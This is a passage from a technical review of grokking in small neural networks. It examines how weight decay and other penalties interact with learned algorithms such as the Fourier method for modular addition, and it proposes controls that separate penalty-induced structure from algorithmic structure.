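The two groups overlap, however. The memorisers' norms covered a much wider range, and the most efficient memorisers needed less norm than the rule did. A small norm for a given logit is therefore not enough to identify a rule, and has to be compared with the norms of memorisers of the same number of examples. The norm also varied between networks that had learned the rule, perhaps because some sets of frequencies need less norm than others.

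### Taking examples away

If the number of training examples determines whether the rule or a memorised list needs smaller weights, removing enough examples should make a network switch from the rule to the list. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they answered every one correctly, then continued training on a small subset. On small enough subsets, test accuracy fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, which they call ungrokking. The smaller dataset contained no wrong answers. On this theory, weight decay replaced a working algorithm with a memorised list because the list could fit the remaining examples with smaller weights.

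With training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above Varma and colleagues' estimate of the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs from random starts ended with middling test accuracy, as if both circuits had survived. The critical size is not a sharp threshold, though, and Varma and colleagues call it an oversimplified concept. Networks that had first learned the rule on the full dataset reached a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 pairs, but a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs.

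Their theory also predicts that the critical size does not depend on the strength of weight decay, since a larger $\lambda$ multiplies the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. The ungrokking runs are consistent with this. For addition, the curves of test accuracy against dataset size are almost the same for every strength they tried.

A result from Nanda and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they changed the modulus from 113 to 53, their transformers never generalised with $\lambda=1$ but did with $\lambda=5$. The five networks they analysed used three or four key frequencies each, and the Fourier algorithm explained 88% to 98% of the variance in their logits. So the stronger penalty led to a different algorithm rather than just shrinking the weights of a network that memorised. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the smaller addition table is easier to memorise, so weight decay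 has to be stronger before it favours the rule. The training answers take about 4,800 bits at modulus 53, compared with 26,000 at modulus 113.

One way to reconcile the two results is to drop the assumption that both circuits' logits grow with the same power of their norm. The factor $\lambda$ cancels only under this assumption. If the powers differ, which circuit incurs the smaller penalty depends on how large the logits are, and stronger weight decay makes the logits smaller.

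A simpler explanation is that the $\lambda=1$ runs were too short. If the runs lasted 40,000 epochs like the main experiment, $\lambda=5$ removed as much of an unused weight as $\lambda=1$ would in 200,000 epochs. Nanda and colleagues also saw no grokking within 40,000 epochs when they trained on 20% of the pairs at modulus 113, or about 2,550. Yet one run by Varma and colleagues, with only 1,532 pairs, stayed near 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs and then reached 100%. Failing to generalise in 40,000 epochs is therefore weak evidence that memorising incurred a smaller penalty. Training the modulus-53 networks for much longer at $\lambda=1$ would help decide between the explanations.

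The amount of memorising alone also doesn't easily explain the modulus-401 runs. Networks trained on 10% of the pairs memorised about 16,000 answers, or 139,000 bits, and never generalised, while those trained on 20% generalised immediately. The rule also needs more weights as the modulus grows, because the embedding and output matrices must cover every number, so the critical number of examples can't be the same for every modulus.

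### What each penalty charges for

Which rule has the smallest penalty also depends on the type of penalty. In the earlier linear model with a single training example and inputs 2 and 1, a label of 10 can be fitted exactly by many pairs of weights. Of these, $(4, 2)$ has the smallest L2 penalty and $(5, 0)$ has the smallest L1 penalty. If the true rule is to multiply the first input by 5, a weak L1 penalty leads to it and weight decay does not. If the true weights are 4 and 2, weak weight decay leads to them and an L1 penalty does not. If the true rule is to multiply the second input by 10, both penalties miss it, but the L1 penalty still produces the same zero as when it finds the right rule.

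*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) gives a more general version of this argument. Under certain conditions, training with a weak penalty first fits the examples without moving far from the starting weights. It then takes on the order of $1/(\eta\beta)$ further steps, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, to approach the lowest penalty that any fitting solution can have. The model groks if the solution it reaches this way generalises. In a linear model whose true weights were sparse, an L1 penalty led to grokking. With an L2 penalty alone, the test error changed abruptly late in training, but the model did not generalise, whatever the size of its starting weights.

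A small fully connected network trained on addition modulo 97 also grokked with an L1, an L2 or a nuclear-norm penalty. Grokking took longer when the penalty was weaker. Under the L1 penalty, the L2 norm rose without harming generalisation, so a falling L2 norm cannot have selected the rule in those runs.

Nanda and colleagues got the opposite result when they replaced weight decay with an L1 penalty. They trained three transformers from different random starts at each penalty strength (1, 10 and 100), and none of the nine grokked. They guess that L1 favours networks with few active neurons, whereas the Fourier algorithm needs few frequencies but spreads each one over many weights.

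We can check part of this guess. A Fourier transform doesn't change a sum of squares, so an L2 penalty charges the same for a wave as for a single large weight. An L1 penalty does not. For a column of 113 weights with an L2 norm of 1, the absolute values add up to:

| Contents of the column | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|
| One nonzero weight | 1 |
| Random numbers | about 8.5 |
| A cosine wave | about 9.6 |

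An L1 penalty therefore makes the Fourier algorithm expensive compared with a solution that uses very few weights, but only slightly more expensive than dense, random-looking weights of the same L2 norm. For the guess to be right, there would have to be a sparse way to fit the training pairs. It also has to allow for the networks that did grok under L1:

| | Transformer, no grokking under L1 | Fully connected network, grokking under L1 |
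|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113, 30% of the pairs | Addition modulo 97, 40% of the pairs |
| How the two numbers meet | Attention and ReLU units learn to combine them | The architecture combines their vectors entry by entry, apparently by multiplying them |
| L1 strength | 1, 10 and 100 | Several values, with slower grokking at smaller ones |

The second row could matter a great deal because the Fourier algorithm needs products such as $\cos\theta\cos\varphi$, and a network that multiplies the two embeddings gets them without using any weights. The L1 penalty on the same algorithm may therefore be small enough in one architecture and too large in the other. However, high test accuracy alone does not establish that the fully connected network uses the Fourier algorithm.

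The strength of the penalty could also explain the failures. It is unclear from the description of the transformer runs whether the penalty sums the absolute weights or averages them. If it sums them, a strength of 1 is very large, because any network whose absolute weights total more than $\ln 113\approx4.7$, the loss from guessing, would have a higher total loss than a network with all its weights at zero. With about 226,000 weights, the average absolute weight could be only 0.00002 before this happened. Raising the strength to 10 or 100 would then make little difference, because Nanda and colleagues passed the L1 gradient through the optimiser's rescaling. When the penalty dominates the gradient, this rescaling moves every weight towards zero by about one step size per step, whatever the penalty's strength. These nine runs are therefore weak evidence that L1 penalties prevent networks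 from learning the Fourier algorithm.

### How weight decay might build the rule

The circuit-efficiency argument assumes that a network develops the rule's circuit slowly, and compares that circuit's efficiency with that of memorising. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) ask how weight decay could help to build the circuit. They study networks trained with squared loss and an L2 penalty.

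Consider one pattern that the outputs on the training set can follow, such as a wave at one of the frequencies in modular addition. Let $y$ be the strength of this pattern in the labels, and let $\Lambda$ measure how strongly small changes to the weights can move the outputs along it. If $\Lambda$ stayed fixed, a network with one hidden layer and no biases would leave the following share of the pattern unlearned:

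$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda+2\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$ (in the theory's normalised units), this is 2% for $\Lambda=1$ and 50% for $\Lambda=0.02$. Weight decay therefore leaves the largest relative errors in patterns that the network represents poorly. These errors keep producing gradients after the network has classified every training example correctly. The gradients can make $\Lambda$ grow, while weight decay shrinks it. In a simplified model with a single pattern, the two balance at

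$$\Lambda_*=-\lambda+\sqrt{\lambda^2+ay},$$

where $a$ says how strongly the remaining error makes $\Lambda$ grow. With $\lambda=0.15$ and $a=1$, a pattern with $y=1$ settles at 0.86, and a pattern that is absent from the labels ($y=0$) fades to zero.

In this theory, weight decay removes what the labels don't support, and the error it leaves behind drives the network to learn new features. But labels can support a pattern without following a rule. Random labels, for example, contain a little of very many patterns. If a target of the same total size covers 100 patterns evenly, each has $y=0.1$ and settles at 0.20 for the same $a$. The penalty would keep those patterns weaker than the rule's pattern but would not remove them.

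Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on 70% of the pairs for addition modulo 23, one for each combination of 84 step sizes and 90 strengths of weight decay. Three of them illustrate how the outcome changes:

| Step size | Weight decay | Share of an unused weight left after 24,000 steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.000033 | 50% | Memorised |
| 2.36 | 0.00012 | 0.1% | Grokked |
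| 1.43 | 0.00125 | Practically none | Fitted most training pairs, then forgot them |

In the last run, training accuracy peaked at 95% and ended at 20%. A penalty that strong prevents the network from keeping any solution, so it doesn't select one.

The networks that grokked started to generalise after a time roughly proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$, much like the delays that Manir and Rupa measured. Pracher and colleagues warn that this timing does not show that a network is learning new features, because linear regression with weight decay can have the same delay even though its features never change. Their better evidence of feature learning comes from a network trained on addition modulo 97. The periodic structure in how its outputs respond to weight changes kept getting stronger long after it had fitted the training set.

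They also tested whether it helps to have some of that structure early. They trained 40 pairs of networks that shared their data and starting weights. For the first 3,000 steps, an additional penalty pulled this structure in one network of each pair towards that of an already trained network. These networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. Weight decay was the same in both groups, so how quickly it leads to the rule depends on what the network has already learned. Because none of the experiments used random labels or removed weight decay, they can't establish how much restructuring would happen without a rule or without the penalty.

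### Transformers with almost no weights

Sparsity constraints can also make algorithms easier to find in language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They fixed the share of zeros in advance, as pruning does and an L1 penalty does not, so the zeros cannot show whether the model has learned a rule.

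The evidence for rules comes from the circuits that remain after pruning. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a single or a double quote should close a string. For each task, they pruned as many neurons and channels as possible while keeping the loss below a target. At equal training loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense one. Part of this gap may come from their main measure of size, which counts the nonzero weights in a circuit. A dense model has many more nonzero weights between any two connected sets of neurons, so its circuit would measure larger even if both circuits used the same number of neurons.

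The individual circuits are more convincing. The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects quote marks, another distinguishes single from double quotes, and an attention head copies the type of quote to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that long lists would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and the full model did make these mistakes. They examined only three tasks this closely and picked them because they looked simple.

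Dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes on long lists as the sparse models, so they may use a similar algorithm. If they do, sparsity made the algorithm easier to read but was not needed to select it. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size also worsened the models' predictions, so the constraint removed useful computation as well as clutter.

The main comparison is between sparse and dense models trained on the same code. An equally sparse model trained on data without a rule, such as code with shuffled continuations, would control for the effect of sparsity alone. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually. Its control is also a dense language model, Pythia-70m. The paper counts the zeros as trivially interpretable,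 but they would be so even in a model that had learned nothing.

A sparse memoriser could also be readable. In the network that Zhang and colleagues constructed to fit any labels, we can say exactly what each neuron does, which is to correct the output for one more training example. The string-closing circuit is different because its nine connections handle far more programs than they could store one by one.

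### Selecting and shrinking

A penalty can select a rule over a memorised list only if both would fit the training set, the rule incurs less of that particular penalty, and training can move the network from the list to the rule. With random labels, the first condition fails, and the penalty instead pushes the network towards the list that incurs the least penalty. With too few examples, the second fails, and weight decay can even undo a rule the network has already learned. The third can fail because the penalty is too weak for the length of the run, or so strong that the network cannot fit its labels at all.

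Once a network relies on the rule, further compression may just shrink the weights, as in the brackets network that Xu trained. Low rank at the end of such a run is weak evidence of why the network learned the rule. A small norm is better evidence, but only if a network that memorised the same number of examples under the same penalty would have needed a larger norm.

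## How can structure imposed by a penalty be told apart from structure due to an algorithm?

A fair test of the penalty needs a network for each of the four combinations of labels and penalty.

### Four networks

For addition modulo 113, an experimenter can make two training sets from the same 3,830 pairs, one with the true answers and one with those answers shuffled at random among the pairs, so that each answer occurs as often as before but there is no rule to learn. The experimenter trains two networks on each set, one with weight decay and one without, keeping the architecture, random initialization and step size the same. The experimenter then applies the same measure of compressibility to all four networks and repeats everything with other random initializations.

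Here are two possible outcomes, with invented numbers for the effective rank (exponentiated) of one layer:

| | Penalty is the cause: with it | Without it | Algorithm is the main cause: with penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 20 | 100 | 12 | 40 |
| Shuffled labels | 24 | 102 | 90 | 100 |

In the left half, the penalty lowers the rank by 80 under true labels and by 78 under shuffled ones, while switching from shuffled to true labels lowers it by at most 4. A network with no rule to learn still gets down to a rank of 24, so a rank of 20 is not by itself a sign of a clean algorithm. In the right half, switching to true labels lowers the rank by 78 with the penalty and by 60 without it, while the penalty lowers it by only 10 under shuffled labels.

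In the right half, the whole fall from 100 to 12 splits into

$$88 = 60 + 10 + 18,$$

where 60 comes from the labels alone, 10 from the penalty alone, and 18 appears only when both are present. One would expect such a remainder if weight decay clears away weights that the rule has made unnecessary. Its size depends on the scale, however. As ratios, the same ranks give $8.3 \approx 2.5\times1.1\times3.0$, and the joint effect becomes the largest of the three. It is therefore better to publish all four ranks than to credit each cause with a percentage.

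Both networks trained on true labels must also have learned the rule. Without weight decay, this may require StableMax or a larger training fraction. If so, all four networks should use the same change. Even then, a gap between true and shuffled labels shows only that some regularity in the labels matters, without identifying an algorithm.

### Matching the loss and the length of the run

Suppose the penalty in the right half is so strong that the network with shuffled labels fits only 60% of them. It has fewer answers to store, so its rank might be 30 instead of 90. The penalty would then seem to explain most of the compression, although the rank is lower because the network failed to memorise. This is a real risk, because the nuclear-norm penalty in *Spectral Weight Decay* reduced memorisation of wrong labels.

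One remedy is to compare the four networks at a training loss they all reach. But shuffled labels usually take longer to fit, which gives weight decay more time to act. Matching the networks on loss can therefore leave them with different numbers of training steps, and vice versa. The safest course is to record the whole run, compare the networks at equal loss and at equal steps, and trust a difference only if it appears in both comparisons.

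The measure should also be read only after it has settled, because compression can lag behind generalisation by thousands of steps. Truong proposes an audit that records separately when the network generalises and when the measure settles, checks that the final value lies on a plateau, flags runs that end too soon, and sets aside networks that never fully generalised. One should also test for the rule again at the end, because a network can stop generalising if training continues. Truong cites work by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy fell back to chance late in training while training accuracy stayed perfect.

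### How far existing studies fill the four cases

No published study seems to measure compressibility in all four cases. Studies usually omit the rank or the share of zeros in a network that fits shuffled labels under a penalty. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues, Varma and colleagues, and Yunis all lack this measurement.

Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, took more care over the training loss. He trained a fully connected network on MNIST with true and with shuffled labels until both versions fitted over 99% of their training labels, and also compared the two at equal training loss throughout the run. He did the same kind of comparison at the end of training for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, without weight decay. His effective rank is exponentiated, uses squared singular values and divides by the largest possible value:

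| Layer | Random start | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network, input layer | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 network, first fully connected layer | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The memoriser has the higher rank in the CIFAR-10 layer, as expected if compressibility is a sign of a learned rule, but the lower rank in the MNIST input layer. A possible reason is that every update to an input layer is a combination of training images, so the larger updates needed for memorising may stretch the matrix mainly in the few directions in which digits vary most. An experimenter who chose the layer after seeing these results could support either conclusion.

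Loftus varied weight decay only in networks trained on true labels, using 180 combinations of width, depth, step size and decay strength. Across these networks, the effective rank of one layer accounted for only 9% of the variation in test accuracy. When he fixed the settings and varied the share of random labels from 0% to 100%, it accounted for 75%. (Both figures come from predicting each case from the others.) A measure can thus track the labels well under one training recipe but be unreliable when the recipe also changes. The total L2 norm accounted for only 4% even with fixed settings.

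*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) also permutes between 0% and 100% of the training labels, in modular arithmetic. Its transformer grokked consistently with up to 10% of the labels permuted. But the paper measures the shape of the embedding, such as whether the tokens form a loop, not how far the weights compress.

### Renumbering the tokens

A different test uses the order of the numbers. Neither weight decay nor an L1 penalty depends on which row of an embedding belongs to 5 and which to 6. If $P$ shuffles the 113 rows of the embedding $W$, then

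$$\|PW\|=\|W\|,$$

and the sum of absolute values, the zeros and the singular values also stay the same. A Fourier transform, on the other hand, depends entirely on the order. A smooth wave over the numbers 0 to 112 becomes noise when one renumbers them at random.

If the network receives each number as a separate token, its random initialisation and an optimiser such as AdamW also treat all the numbers alike. Training on randomly chosen pairs with completely shuffled labels is therefore just as likely to produce $PW$, which is $W$ with its rows reordered, as $W$ itself. This allows an exact test, in which one computes the Gini coefficient of the embedding's Fourier components, then recomputes it after each of 999 random reorderings of the rows. Under shuffled labels, the probability that the original value exceeds all 999 others is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever the strength of the penalty.

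The baseline has to be computed from the trained matrix itself, with its tokens randomly renumbered. A random embedding with 128 numbers per token has a Gini coefficient of about 0.04. If a penalty has reduced the embedding to ten equally strong directions, random renumbering gives about 0.12, because each wave's strength then depends on fewer numbers and varies more by chance. Comparing a trained low-rank embedding with a full-rank random one could therefore make structure imposed by the penalty look algorithmic. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay scored between 0.55 and 0.80, far above either baseline.

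Manir and Rupa found that embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies in three networks: a fully connected network with ReLU units, another with GELU units, and a transformer. They trained each network once, with weight decay, and all three learned addition modulo 97.

Passing the test shows that the weights reflect the labels' dependence on the order of the numbers, but not how much the penalty sharpened that structure. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), weight decay prunes frequencies that the network doesn't need, and it alone drives the last stage of grokking. A penalty that treats all frequencies alike can still increase the concentration once the loss keeps some of them from shrinking.

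A network can also fail the test because the experimenter picked the wrong order. In multiplication modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through all the nonzero numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this list, counted from 0, modulo 6. For example, 3 is $3^1$ and 2 is $3^2$, so their product is $3^3$, which is 6 modulo 7. The embeddings of a network that multiplies this way are waves in the new order but may look irregular in the usual one. For most tasks, nobody knows the right order or the right set of waves. Anyone who searches through many candidates has to run the same search on the renumbered matrices, or chance patterns will look significant.

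### Removing the frequencies

Waves in the weights might still play no part in the network's answers. Nanda and colleagues checked this by removing waves from the logits. Besides their main network, they trained four more from other random starts. Each used only three or four key frequencies, and which ones differed from run to run:

| Run | Test loss | Key frequencies removed | All other frequencies removed |
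|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000021 | 6.5 | 0.000000057 |
| 2 | 0.00000021 | 11 | 0.000000062 |
| 3 | 0.00000021 | 6.7 | 0.000000055 |
| 4 | 0.00000023 | 6.8 | 0.000000060 |

Without their key frequencies, the networks did worse than guessing, which gives a loss of 4.7. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss by more than two thirds.

The logits, as functions of $a$ and $b$, have $113^2=12{,}769$ Fourier components, and each key frequency accounts for eight of them. Four key frequencies therefore account for 32 components, or 0.25% of the total. A memorised list of random answers would be spread over all 12,769 components, so removing those 32 would hardly affect it, and keeping only those 32 would destroy it.

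Many ablations are less informative than those that test a specific algorithm. If a penalty has compressed a memoriser to ten strong directions, deleting all the weak ones will barely change its training loss, because they contain very little. Nanda and colleagues instead removed the parts that correspond to the Fourier algorithm, or kept only those parts, and measured the loss on pairs outside the training set. In the main network, they also did this to the outputs of the MLP units. Keeping only the ten directions that belong to the five key frequencies halved the test loss, and removing those ten raised it to 5.27. The low rank of the output matrices is therefore part of how this network adds.

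The ablation results establish that these networks depend on the Fourier algorithm, but not why training produced the waves. All the networks were trained with a weight decay of 1, so the results don't show how compressible they would be if they had learned the algorithm without a penalty.

### A rule and a memorised list in one network

Any comparison between separate networks may be confounded by differences in loss or training time. Doshi, Das and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023) by training one network to both learn a rule and memorise random labels. They used addition modulo 97, trained on half of the 9,409 pairs, and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. These roughly 1,650 corrupted labels take about 10,900 bits to store.

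The network had one hidden layer of 500 units, each of which squares its input. Squaring makes the Fourier algorithm easy to build, since

$$(\cos\theta+\cos\varphi)^2=\cos^2\theta+2\cos\theta\cos\varphi+\cos^2\varphi$$

contains the product $\cos\theta\cos\varphi$ that the algorithm needs. With the right waves in every neuron, the unwanted terms cancel across a wide layer.

Each neuron has three lists of 97 weights: one for the first number, one for the second, and one for the possible answers. To measure how periodic a list is, Doshi and colleagues take its Fourier transform $\tilde u$ and compute the inverse participation ratio (IPR), $\sum_k|\tilde u_k|^4/\left(\sum_k|\tilde u_k|^2\right)^2$. A list with $m$ nonzero Fourier components of equal magnitude scores $1/m$, and a neuron's score is the average of its three lists' scores. Manning-Coe and colleagues later used the same score to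 compare grokked and steadily trained networks.

Without any weight decay, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the test pairs and also memorised nearly all the corrupted labels. The scores of its neurons fell into two groups, one high and one low. To find out what each group did, Doshi and colleagues removed neurons one at a time:

| Neurons removed | Test pairs | Uncorrupted training pairs | Corrupted training labels |
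|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores first | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy stays high | The network forgets them |
| Highest scores first | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | The network keeps fitting them |

The periodic neurons apply the rule and the others store the exceptions. Both groups come from the same run, which used no penalty, so neither a penalty nor a difference in training can explain why the periodic neurons are so much more concentrated on a few frequencies. This is the most direct evidence that algorithmic structure can form without a penalty, but it concerns concentration in the Fourier basis, not norm, zeros or rank.

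### Full inversion

Doshi and colleagues then added weight decay, which changed how the network divided its neurons between the two jobs:

| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Test pairs | Corrupted training pairs | Scores of the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all correct | Gives the corrupted labels | A high and a low group |
| 5 | Nearly all correct | Gives some corrupted and some true answers | More neurons score high |
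| 15 | All correct | Gives the true answers | Almost all score high |
| 20 | Correct at first, then at chance | At chance by the end | – |

They call the result at $\lambda=15$ full inversion because the network does better on the test pairs than on the training set. Its training accuracy levels off near 65%, the share of labels left uncorrupted. On the other 35% it gives the correct sum, although it was trained to give a wrong one. For a corrupted pair, the logits have one peak at the true answer and another at the corrupted label, and weight decay lowers the corrupted label's peak relative to the true answer's. At $\lambda=5$ the two peaks are about equally high, and removing the periodic neurons made the network fit more of the corrupted labels.

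At $\lambda=20$, the network first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights collapsed towards zero. All these penalties are very strong. With the step size of 0.01 used here, $\lambda=15$ shrinks every weight by 15% at each step.

Weight decay made the average neuron more periodic, but the networks' training losses did not match, which complicates the explanation. The network at $\lambda=15$ no longer stores 10,900 bits of exceptions, so it needs fewer irregular neurons. The penalty therefore raised the average periodicity score mainly by changing what the network learned. Circuit efficiency predicts this kind of selection, which would not happen if all the labels were random. Dropout also made more neurons periodic and led to full inversion. BatchNorm, which rescales each neuron's output across a batch of examples, also led to full inversion but did not change the scores much. It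 turned down the output of the memorising neurons instead of replacing them, so a network can stop memorising while its weights still contain those neurons.

The results depend on the setup. Doshi and colleagues used squared error, which avoids softmax collapse. With the usual softmax loss, networks needed much more regularisation, and full inversion occurred only in a narrow range of weight decay. ReLU networks also needed more regularisation than networks with squaring units. In one-layer transformers and deeper ReLU networks, stronger weight decay again favoured periodic input weights. On MNIST, weight decay also led to full inversion, but digit recognition has no known set of waves, so nobody could sort the neurons the same way.

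### Rules hidden under wrong labels

Later work found that the division between neurons is less clean in ReLU networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 113, sometimes corrupting more than 80% of the training labels. When many labels were wrong, removing neurons with low scores improved test accuracy only a little. They then kept every neuron but filtered its weights, finding the strongest frequency in its output weights and discarding all other frequencies from all three lists. With 80% of the labels corrupted, the filtered network answered nearly all the test pairs correctly, while the discarded part still fitted many of the corrupted labels. The rule and the memorised answers thus share neurons but largely occupy different frequencies within them.

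The filtered network is also much more compressible. Before filtering, a neuron has three lists of 113 weights, or 339 numbers. After filtering, seven numbers describe it completely: one frequency, three strengths and three phases (the positions of the waves' peaks). That is about 48 times fewer. The original network can't be compressed this much without losing its memorised labels. A network can therefore contain a clean algorithm even if it compresses badly by every usual measure.

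*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an even larger gap. It extracted the phases of the strongest waves from ReLU networks with a test accuracy of 0.40% and used them to build idealised networks, which reached 95.8%.

Such methods force every neuron into a pure wave, but this alone does not supply an algorithm for addition. The phase of a neuron's output wave must also equal the sum of the phases of its two input waves, and both papers found this relation in the trained weights. A good control would be to apply the same extraction to a network trained on completely shuffled labels, where it should do no better than chance.

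These results also limit which networks can serve as memorisers in the four-case comparison. A network trained with 80% of its labels wrong can fail almost every test question and still have the rule in its weights. If such a network compressed well, either the penalty or the rule could be the reason. The shuffled half of the comparison therefore needs labels that contain no trace of the rule.
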